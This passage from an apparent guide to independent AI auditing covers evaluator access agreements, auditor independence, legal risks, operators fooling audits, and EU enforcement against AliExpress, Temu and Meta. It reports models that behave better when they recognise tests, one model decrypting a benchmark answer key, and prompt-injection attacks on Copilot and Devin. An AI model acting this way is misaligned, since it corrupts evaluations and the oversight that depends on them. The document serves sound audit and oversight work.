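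3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It was still a change of direction. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted many of the best-qualified evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development.

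The third layer, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), leaves open what makes an auditor independent, who pays for the audit and who may publish the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, claims that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

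On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

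Anthropic was the first to announce an agreement under its pledge. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

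These terms apply only to the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators work on narrow questions and need approval to publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

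OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will test whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
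- Goodfire will analyse models during training. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which makes its role closer to research support than to an audit.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives its six specialists narrower access than an employee has. They can examine code, training data and unfinished versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees they can speak to. It may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unflattering.

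Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that auditors learn from such conversations what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

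The table compares the terms of five arrangements.

| Evaluator | What it could or can see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, Hugging Face inquiry | Transcripts, messages and interviews, but no queries to the main model | Its report, from which OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions independently |
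| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, with three exclusions | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it may criticise |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Models, code and data relevant to agreed claims, and selected staff | Its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

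The right to publish a conclusion is worth much less without the right to publish the evidence. If Apollo reported that OpenAI's safeguards would miss a certain kind of behaviour and OpenAI withheld the supporting transcripts, readers would have to trust Apollo. They would know more if Apollo could at least describe what was withheld, as METR can at Anthropic.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

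The best argument for embedding evaluators in a company is that they find things outsiders can't. In their summer pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for up to three weeks, and the two found several weaknesses in a monitoring system that no customer can query. OpenAI said it had since patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Embedding is also fast, as the Hugging Face inquiry published a report within six weeks of the intrusion becoming public, while a vetted researcher under the EU's Digital Services Act could wait almost eight months just for data.

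The main argument against testing by invitation is that the company can withdraw the invitation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence as the freedom to choose methods, interpret results and publish without undue influence, and the ability to run, repeat and sustain tests. The paper examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, funding or model access it needed never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and includes no embedded evaluators, but the same reasoning applies to METR's $400,000 of credits. OpenAI could have refused to supply them, and without them the researchers could not have analysed most of the transcripts.

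Industrial pollution audits provide better evidence about the effects of how auditors are paid. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment that tested an alternative. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements.

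Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Judging an AI company's safeguards is much harder than measuring smoke, so a lenient auditor of AI has more room to defend a favourable verdict.

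Financial auditing takes a different approach, but the company still pays the auditor. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor, and set up a public board to inspect auditors. The White House accord also calls for an independent board committee, but its stated job is to receive auditors' reports and see that the company fixes problems. A company could improve on the accord by letting that committee choose the auditor too.

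Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Those examiners, however, work for a regulator with the legal power to inspect. Banks help fund some of these regulators through compulsory fees, but they can't replace an examiner whose findings they dislike. Anthropic chose METR and can decide whether to continue the arrangement.

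Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets some limits on evaluators' dependence on the companies they evaluate, such as not owning shares in them. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose public disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. The Gujarat results suggest adding a common fund that pays auditors and assigns them to companies. AI companies could finance the fund without choosing who examines them.

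Embedded evaluators will probably remain few, because the company must give each one security clearance, office space and staff time. They are best suited to questions about internal safeguards, training and unreleased models. Most of the audits in earlier sections, including those involving invented voters and grocery prices, needed no inside access, and the researchers could publish without asking anyone.

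### Bans, lawsuits and visas

Testing without permission often breaks a service's terms. The company's easiest response is to close the auditor's account. In early 2024, the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned his account, then banned two more that he opened to continue testing. A banned auditor can't repeat the test, so auditors should save the full prompts, outputs and times outside the service as they go.

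Researchers at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, for which volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw on Facebook. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive. Facebook argued that the extension threatened users' privacy and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The letter undermined Facebook's justification but did not oblige it to restore the accounts.

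Researchers in the United States used to worry more about criminal law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and they feared that breaking a website's terms might count. Christian Sandvig, whose list of audit designs appears in the first section, and other researchers sued the government before testing job sites for discrimination with invented applicants and employers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that merely breaking the sites' terms would not violate the act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced a threat of prosecution.

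The decision came from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly but left open whether a written policy alone can make access unauthorised. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites was not enough to justify federal charges. This makes prosecution for an ordinary sock-puppet audit unlikely. But the department can change its policy, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing for breach of contract.

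In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published reports accusing X of tolerating hate speech. X claimed that the group had broken X's terms of service by scraping posts and had improperly accessed data through another organisation's account with a monitoring service. X sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

In March 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed X's suit and wrote that it was about punishing the group for its speech. He found that X was trying to recover losses caused by the reports without showing that they were false, which a defamation case would have required. X appealed. The decision helps auditors whose findings cost a company money, but it doesn't establish a general right to scrape. Even a successful defence takes time and money for legal fees, which is harder on a freelance researcher than on a university.

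Governments can also act against auditors. In December 2025, the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They included Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act; the leaders of the German group HateAid; and Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Ahmed already lived in the United States as a permanent resident. He sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

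The bans targeted campaigning and regulation as well as research, so they don't show that a technical audit alone would lead to a ban. But they create a new risk for European auditors of American platforms, because complying with a website's terms offers no protection. An auditor who needs to travel to the United States, or who employs people there, should consider this risk before publishing.

The safest designs avoid the company's systems. An auditor who downloads an open-weight model has no account that the company could close, although the model's licence still applies. An auditor who has to use invented accounts should get legal advice in the country where they work and, if possible, in the one where the company is based.

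### Why companies limit access

Companies also have legitimate reasons to restrict auditors. An agent's logs may contain customers' private messages, and a description of a weak safeguard could help an attacker. Goyal and colleagues note that someone can use even ordinary queries to extract training data, work out how a model is built or train a cheaper copy. A company may be unable to tell a researcher who sends a hundred thousand varied prompts from a competitor copying the model.

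Companies worry that embedded evaluators will take secrets to a rival. In the summer pilot, OpenAI dealt with this by accompanying the researchers and giving them devices that never left the building. Such precautions help keep secrets inside the company without limiting what the auditor can examine.

Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with publication, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, how a developer trained a model may explain why it cheats on tests. Companies have other motives for hiding such a fact, so outsiders cannot easily judge a refusal that cites trade secrets. The same difficulty affected METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to the report, participating companies shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, but they approved which non-public details could appear.

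An auditor can limit what a company redacts by agreeing with it on the categories of redaction before seeing any evidence, as METR did at Anthropic. The company then can't invent a new category to hide an embarrassing result. A regulator or a second auditor could also read the full report and state whether each redaction falls within its category.

### Safe harbours

Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that AI developers make two promises to them:

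- *A legal safe harbour.* The company won't sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting what they find.
- *A technical safe harbour.* The company won't close such researchers' accounts for testing. If its automated systems do so by mistake, the researchers can appeal to someone who has to give reasons.

The second promise matters because a jailbreak looks the same to an automated filter whether the sender is a researcher or a criminal. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, so that the company can't pick only friendly ones. Vouching would also help a company tell an audit from an attempt to copy its model.

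Software companies have made similar promises to security researchers for years. When the proposal came out, OpenAI and several other AI developers already gave some legal protection to good-faith security research. But these policies generally didn't cover tests for bias, misinformation or other harmful output, and the companies could still close researchers' accounts. A researcher should therefore check whether a policy covers the model's answers as well as conventional security problems such as stolen passwords.

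A safe harbour that is too broad would protect people who steal data and claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to limit protection to auditors who follow established good practice. The condition should cover auditors' conduct, such as whether they minimise personal data and report dangerous flaws privately first. If protection also required the company's approval for each project, the company could block projects it found unwelcome.

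A company's promise of safe harbour binds only that company, so an auditor who reaches a model through a reseller may need protection from both the reseller and the developer. The people behind a hidden influence campaign or an intrusion will not offer safe harbour, so an auditor investigating them has to rely on the law and use only systems and data that the auditor is entitled to use.

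## When the system behaves differently for the auditor

An auditor with a good test and deep access can still get answers that ordinary users never see. The cause may be audit manipulation by the operator or evaluation awareness in the model. Evaluation awareness can mislead the operator's own staff as badly as it misleads an outsider.

### Volkswagen's emissions

The best-known case of audit manipulation involved Volkswagen's diesel cars. American regulators tested new diesel cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published driving schedule. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test.

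In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had engineers at West Virginia University measure the emissions of three diesel cars in normal driving, using portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit on laboratory rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so a diesel could meet it in most normal driving.

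The engineers published the gap in 2014 but didn't accuse anyone of cheating, because their measurements couldn't show what caused it. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems, then admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

An online service can often tell who is asking, which makes it easier to behave differently for an auditor. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found, so the regulators' searches no longer showed how common scams were in the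 rest of Meta's advertising.

A discrepancy doesn't prove staging, however. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during the 2020 study of its political effects, and in 2021 researchers found errors in data the company had given them.

### The bouncer problem

An auditor can ask the operator to explain a decision, but *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) shows why a single explanation proves nothing. A nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin colour won't admit it. If the person is wearing white shoes, the bouncer may say that the club doesn't allow them, and this explanation is consistent with everything the person can see.

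A remote service can decide on forbidden grounds, then present a rule that ignores the forbidden features but happens to give the same result for that customer. Such rules are easy to find, because with yes-or-no decisions, half of all possible rules that ignore those features will agree with any one decision.

The lie is exposed when someone else in white shoes is let in. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if they match on every legitimate feature but get different decisions. A service that uses forbidden features always has at least one such pair, and a service that doesn't has none. The requests in the bank audit, which differ only in the customer's name, are a way to look for such pairs.

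An auditor may have to test many pairs of applicants to find an incoherent one. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on 1,000 German credit records and swapped personal details between applicants. Changing sex and marital status altered the decision in 0.27% of cases. Changing those together with age, employment and foreign status altered it in 4.25%. They calculate that an auditor would need between 160 and 2,555 pairs to be 99% sure of finding an incoherent one, but those numbers correspond to 99.9% confidence. For 99%, the same rates give about 107 to 1,704 pairs.

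The calculation assumes that the service answers the auditor's pairs as it would answer anyone's. An operator who recognises the auditor can make the answers match or limit the number of queries so that the auditor never reaches the inconsistent pair.

### What a fixed set of questions leaves open

Even if the operator can't contradict an earlier answer because the auditor may ask again, it can replace the model after the audit with one that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions and different answers to everyone else. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how much the operator can change the model under this constraint.

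Suppose a lender has 1,000 possible applicants, 500 with Turkish names and 500 with German names. The auditor asks about 50 from each group, and the lender approves 25 of each, so the audit finds no gap. The new model could repeat those 100 decisions while rejecting the other 450 applicants with Turkish names and approving the other 450 with German names. It would then approve 25 of 500 (5%) in the first group and 475 of 500 (95%) in the second.

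The gap could therefore lie anywhere between 90 points in favour of one group and 90 points in favour of the other. If the auditor has covered shares a and b of the two groups, the width of this range is:

2 − (a + b)

In this case, the formula gives 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8, or 180 percentage points. It depends only on the number of questions from each group, so if the model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, a cleverly chosen set of questions protects no better than a random one. Asking about half of each group would still allow a gap of 50 points.

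This is a worst case, and a lender that treated its customers this way would lose money. Godinot and colleagues also tested ordinary models on three datasets, with the auditor seeing a tenth of the cases. Simple linear models left little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets, but flexible tree-based models allowed nearly the maximum possible manipulation on two of the three. The experiments didn't include the large neural networks behind chatbots, which are even more flexible.

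Random samples still measure the model that answered the questions, as the sample-size calculations for the bank audit assumed. But the auditor needs another reason to believe that the same model serves the public before and after the test. Repeating the old questions won't provide that reason, so later checks should use new questions at times the operator can't predict.

### Secret answers and second sources

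An auditor who already knows some of the right answers can look for signs that the operator is lying. To make an unfair model look fair, an operator has to change some of the model's answers, and many of the changed answers will be wrong. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who holds a set of cases with known outcomes and flags an operator that gets too many of them wrong.

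The operator must not know which cases these are. If it does, it can choose answers that look both fair and accurate. Public test sets are therefore no use for this purpose.

Even when the auditor used secret cases, operators could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 points in simulated audits using census records and photographs of celebrities. With up to 5,000 cases, the auditor eliminated the hidden unfairness in only one of four settings, in which the model predicted whether a person was smiling. Honest models rarely get that wrong, so false answers stand out. They make more mistakes when predicting whether someone has a job, and a dishonest operator can hide its false answers among those mistakes.

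Auditors can instead compare what they get with what users get, which is how the engineers caught Volkswagen. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) argues that an auditor who sees only an interface built for audits can't detect a well-made fake, no matter how many queries they send. The paper cites discrepancies that researchers found between TikTok's official research interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections.

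The two sources rarely match exactly. A recruitment company's audit interface might ask for an applicant's gender, while its public form accepts only a CV. The auditor can guess gender from first names, but will sometimes be wrong. Guesses from French names were right 94.2% of the time. In 127 comparisons, an honest company would therefore produce about seven mismatches by accident. At the 5% significance level, the auditor should become suspicious only if there are more than 12 mismatches.

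In a simulation, the public model gave women favourable results at 24% of the rate for men. The audit interface hid this by reversing 32% of women's unfavourable results. The 127 comparisons detected the manipulation 70% of the time. The paper's formula predicts about 43 mismatches and almost certain detection, which is hard to reconcile with the 70% figure, so that figure is a rough guide at best.

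The auditor must measure the error rate of the guesses independently, because an operator that supplies the rate can claim one high enough to excuse its own manipulation. The comparison also fails if the operator recognises the auditor on the public site. The auditor can reduce that risk by using accounts, payment cards and internet addresses with no link to it, within the legal limits on false accounts. Donated user data reduce the risk further, because the operator answered those users before anyone chose their records for an audit. But donors aren't a random sample, and the auditor needs enough of them to find cases similar to the official ones.

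### Hidden questions and binding answers

A regulator that can dictate the form of an audit has another option, which is to hide the questions. Godinot and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large pool of cases.
2. The operator runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment to the answers. Like the hash of a preregistered plan, it would expose any later change without revealing the answers.
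3. The auditor picks a random sample and retrieves only those answers, using an encryption method that prevents the operator from learning which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the gap between groups and compares some answers with ones obtained elsewhere, for example from the public service.

An operator may need very few false answers to deceive an ordinary audit. With 400 questions divided equally between two groups, it can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. If the auditor can verify five answers, and the operator recognises and avoids one in five of these checks, the chance of catching a changed answer is about 2%. An operator that doesn't know which questions are in the sample has to change answers throughout the pool they are drawn from.

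The table gives the calculated chance of detecting an operator that hides half of its unfairness, if the auditor can verify 50 answers.

| Data and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Hidden questions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of reoffending, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech detection, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement in detection depends on the operator cheating cautiously. In the reoffending example, the operator changes 156 of 2,778 answers to be as sure as possible of passing the fairness test. If it accepted a roughly even chance of passing, it could change only about 78. That is the same share of answers as in the ordinary audit, so the chance of detection would fall back to about 68%. In the hate speech data, one group makes up only 8% of the pool, so the operator needs to change very few answers to pass, and neither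 method works well.

With the encryption, retrieving an answer took only about a thousandth of a second from a small database and under four seconds from one of eight gigabytes. But the commitment binds the operator only to the answers in the pool, so it doesn't show that the public gets answers from the same model.

To show that the auditor and users get the same model, the operator could commit to one by publishing a code computed from its weights. It would then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, which shows, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produced it. Users would need proofs tied to the same commitment too, because otherwise the operator could run a different model for them. Such proofs are still slow for large models, so hardware attestation is the more practical way to tie answers to a fixed version.

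Without proofs, a contract or regulation can still require the operator to name a fixed version, keep a copy and log every change. The operator could still cheat, but would have to falsify records to hide it, and an inspector may discover the falsification. Access to a model's internals can also help, as Goyal and colleagues found in their test of swapped answers.

### Models that recognise the test

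All of these methods assume that a person decided to deceive the auditor. A model can also behave differently in a test without anyone telling it to. Tests often share features such as tidy scenarios, invented companies and conveniently timed temptations, and models can learn to recognise these because their training text includes many published tests.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Those models are now old. Because the researchers asked them directly, the study didn't show whether a model would suspect a test unprompted, or act on that suspicion.

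Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from its automated behaviour tests. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it. Training a model not to mention tests could lower the count even if the model still recognised them just as often.

Two experiments that year gave evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research altered a model's written reasoning about whether its situation was a test. The model took fewer covert actions when the altered reasoning described a test, and more when it described a real situation. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity in Sonnet 4.5 that represented the idea of being tested, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Sonnet 4.5's good test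 results had therefore depended partly on its recognising the tests.

By February 2026, models' awareness of being tested was interfering with outside assessments. Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think the results provided much evidence either way without substantial further work.

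Awareness of being tested can also inflate a model's measured ability. BrowseComp is a web research test with 1,266 questions. Anthropic found two on which Opus 4.6, after long, unsuccessful searches, guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and found and decrypted the answer key. Two questions hardly affect the score, but an auditor who read only the final answers would have counted both as successful research.

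The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated AI laboratory to see whether coding agents would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed sabotage. It also asked models to tell the simulation's transcripts from real ones, and none could do so reliably. However, two Claude models could distinguish test scenarios from real deployment when asked, so passing one realism check doesn't rule out that a model can recognise a test.

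An auditor without access to an agent's internals can estimate how much recognising a test changes its behaviour by running the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If a shopping agent overcharges customers in 1% of the obvious tests and 6% of the realistic ones, the auditor should report both rates and give more weight to the second. If the rates are equal, either recognising a test makes no difference or the agent recognised the realistic version as a test too. Records of the agent's real purchases, donated by customers, could help distinguish these explanations because those purchases weren't tests.

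## Turning a finding into a remedy

Suppose the community group in Germany finishes its audit and finds that the bank's assistant refused 44 of 435 requests under Turkish names and 22 of 435 under German ones. The group can't repair the assistant itself, so it has to persuade the bank, a regulator or a court to act. The bank will probably begin by disputing the result.

### What a finding has to contain

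The group should give the bank's engineers the exact requests, names and settings it used, and the order in which it sent the requests, so that they can repeat the test. The assistant's replies vary, so a repeat should produce a similar gap but not necessarily the same 66 refusals.

The group also needs dated copies of every reply. The bank could update the assistant the day after the report arrives, and nobody could then reproduce the fault. If the group lodges a hash of its records with a lawyer on the day of the test, it can later prove that nobody edited them.

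The requests under German names are the control, as the BMW was in the Volkswagen tests. Without them, the bank could answer that its assistant refuses one in ten requests from everyone.

Before publishing, the group should send the bank its findings and set a deadline for a reply. The bank may spot a mistake or supply facts that outsiders couldn't collect. In the grocery study, the replies from Target and Instacart revealed who had been setting the prices.

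The report should also state how sure the group is. The gap here is 5.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 8.6. That supports a claim that refusals are unequal, but not a claim about the cause or anyone's intentions.

The amount of proof needed depends on who has to act. An engineer may fix a data leak after seeing one repeatable example. In a discrimination case under the EU's Race Equality Directive, a claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. This rule helps outside auditors because they can often show a disparity but rarely explain what caused it. A regulator planning a large fine needs more evidence, because the company can afford to contest every step.

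### Reporting a flaw to the operator

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it and then publishes. Security researchers often allow 90 days. The delay makes sense for a jailbreak or a data leak, which a criminal could use as soon as it became public. A finding of bias gives less reason to wait, since publishing it doesn't help anyone do harm.

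*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. ChatGPT then began refusing such requests. The researchers warned that blocking one prompt does not remove the memorised data from the model. An auditor should therefore re-test with new prompts as well as the reported one.

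Other companies have taken longer. In January 2025, the firm Aim Security told Microsoft that an email with hidden instructions could make its Copilot assistant leak a company's internal data, even if nobody clicked on anything. Microsoft completed its fix in May, and the flaw became public in June. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, reported in April 2025 that instructions on a web page could take over the coding agent Devin. He published his findings in August, more than 120 days later, without having heard of a fix. These well-known cases aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how long a typical company takes.

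AI flaws also fit poorly into a reporting system designed for one vendor's software. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and a fault in a shopping assistant may come from the model, the harness or the retailer's hidden instructions. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a standard report form and a shared centre that would pass each report to every affected company. They also want companies to accept reports of harmful or biased output, which many security programmes exclude, and to offer the safe harbours described earlier.

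### AliExpress and the Commission's own tests

If the operator ignores the report, the auditor can take it to a regulator. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create (Article 34) and reduce them (Article 35). The European Commission opened proceedings against AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, in March 2024. In June 2025 it issued preliminary findings, a formal accusation that the company can answer before any decision. On 20 July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest penalty under the act so far.

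The Commission ran its own tests of AliExpress and used the results as evidence, according to Mondaq (2026). It found that illegal listings, including unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics, stayed online for weeks after someone flagged them. Sellers could avoid product checks by listing goods in the wrong category, and penalised sellers kept trading. The company's recommendation and advertising systems also promoted illegal products, a risk the company had missed in its own assessment.

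AliExpress had relied on a single measure, which did not show whether illegal listings were appearing or coming back in altered form. Mondaq warns other companies against measures that count removals. These counts don't show how many illegal listings remain, since a platform that removes 1,000 of 2,000 reports the same number as one that removes 1,000 of 100,000. An outside auditor can estimate what is left by searching the site as a shopper would.

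The Commission reduced the fine because the law was new and the Commission counted the infringements only up to June 2025. AliExpress called the decision disproportionate (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*) and said it planned to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*).

The company also had to submit an action plan by 20 October 2026. The national regulators' joint board then had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to decide. The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision on any plan by early December, so nearly three years after the case began there was still no public timetable for the repairs.

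### Temu and Meta

The case against Temu, another Chinese marketplace, is a few months further along. The Commission fined it €200 million on 28 May 2026 for underestimating the risk of illegal products in its 2024 assessment. An independent testing organisation had bought goods from Temu on the Commission's behalf. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The announcement gives no percentages. It also describes the chargers as "selected", so the failure rate may not apply to chargers on Temu generally. The Commission also relied on Temu's own reports, its answers to questions, and data from customs and product safety authorities.

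The Commission accepted Temu's action plan on 26 October. Its five measures mostly commit Temu to better analysis, such as studying whether its recommendations spread illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu promised to use "reliable metrics", but *Kommission akzeptiert Temus DSA-Aktionsplan* (2026) notes that the Commission did not say which ones. An external auditor must check the work, according to Fakti.bg's *EC* (2026).

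Within weeks, the Commission accused Temu of a second breach, this time of failing to reduce the risk. Temu required safety test reports for only a small share of products and often didn't check them, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). It also penalised individual stores rather than the traders behind them, so a trader who lost one store could keep selling through another. Temu disputes the findings.

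A better risk assessment would not by itself make a charger safer. Consumer groups in France, Denmark and Germany measured safety more directly in 2025 by buying 81 products from Temu and its competitor SHEIN, 59 of which (73%) failed European safety standards, according to *Black Friday Comes With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny* (Soares, 2026). If the groups had chosen the products by a fixed rule, they could apply it again after Temu's deadline in February 2027 and see whether the failure rate had fallen.

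Meta avoided a fine in one part of its case by promising to change Facebook and Instagram. The Commission had objected that people needed between 11 and 20 clicks to report illegal content, and that they couldn't explain their reasons when appealing moderation decisions. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding. Within four months, Meta must let users reach the reporting form in two clicks and attach an explanation and up to three files to an appeal, according to The Brussels Times. Anyone with an account can check this by counting the clicks, but outsiders can't check Temu's promise of reliable metrics until they know what the metrics are.

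| | AliExpress | Temu | Meta's reporting tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceedings opened | March 2024 | October 2024 | April 2024 |
| Preliminary findings | June 2025 | July 2025 | October 2025 |
| Outcome | €550 million fine, July 2026 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | Binding commitments, November 2026 |
| Time from opening to outcome | 28 months | 19 months | 31 months |
| Next deadline | Action plan, October 2026 | Interim risk assessment, February 2027 | Changes in place, March 2027 |

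On 3 December, three days after accepting those commitments, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. It said that millions of deceptive ads had appeared billions of times in the EU, and that the risk had hardly changed across Meta's first four yearly assessments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. Meta rejected the findings and cited another count of removals, 159 million ads in a year, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. To find out how many scams remain, an auditor would need searches that Meta can't predict, given what it reportedly did with the Japanese regulators' search terms.

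By early December 2026, the Commission had opened more than a dozen proceedings under the act and issued about 20 preliminary findings, according to the German news site inSüdthüringen. It had fined three companies a total of €870 million: AliExpress, Temu and X, whose fine partly concerned access for researchers. It had also accepted binding commitments from other companies. TikTok, for example, promised a fuller and faster advertising archive, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. Critics think the Commission is too hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake. If better services are the goal, the number of fines is a poor measure of success, but the Commission has published little evidence on whether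 the services have improved.

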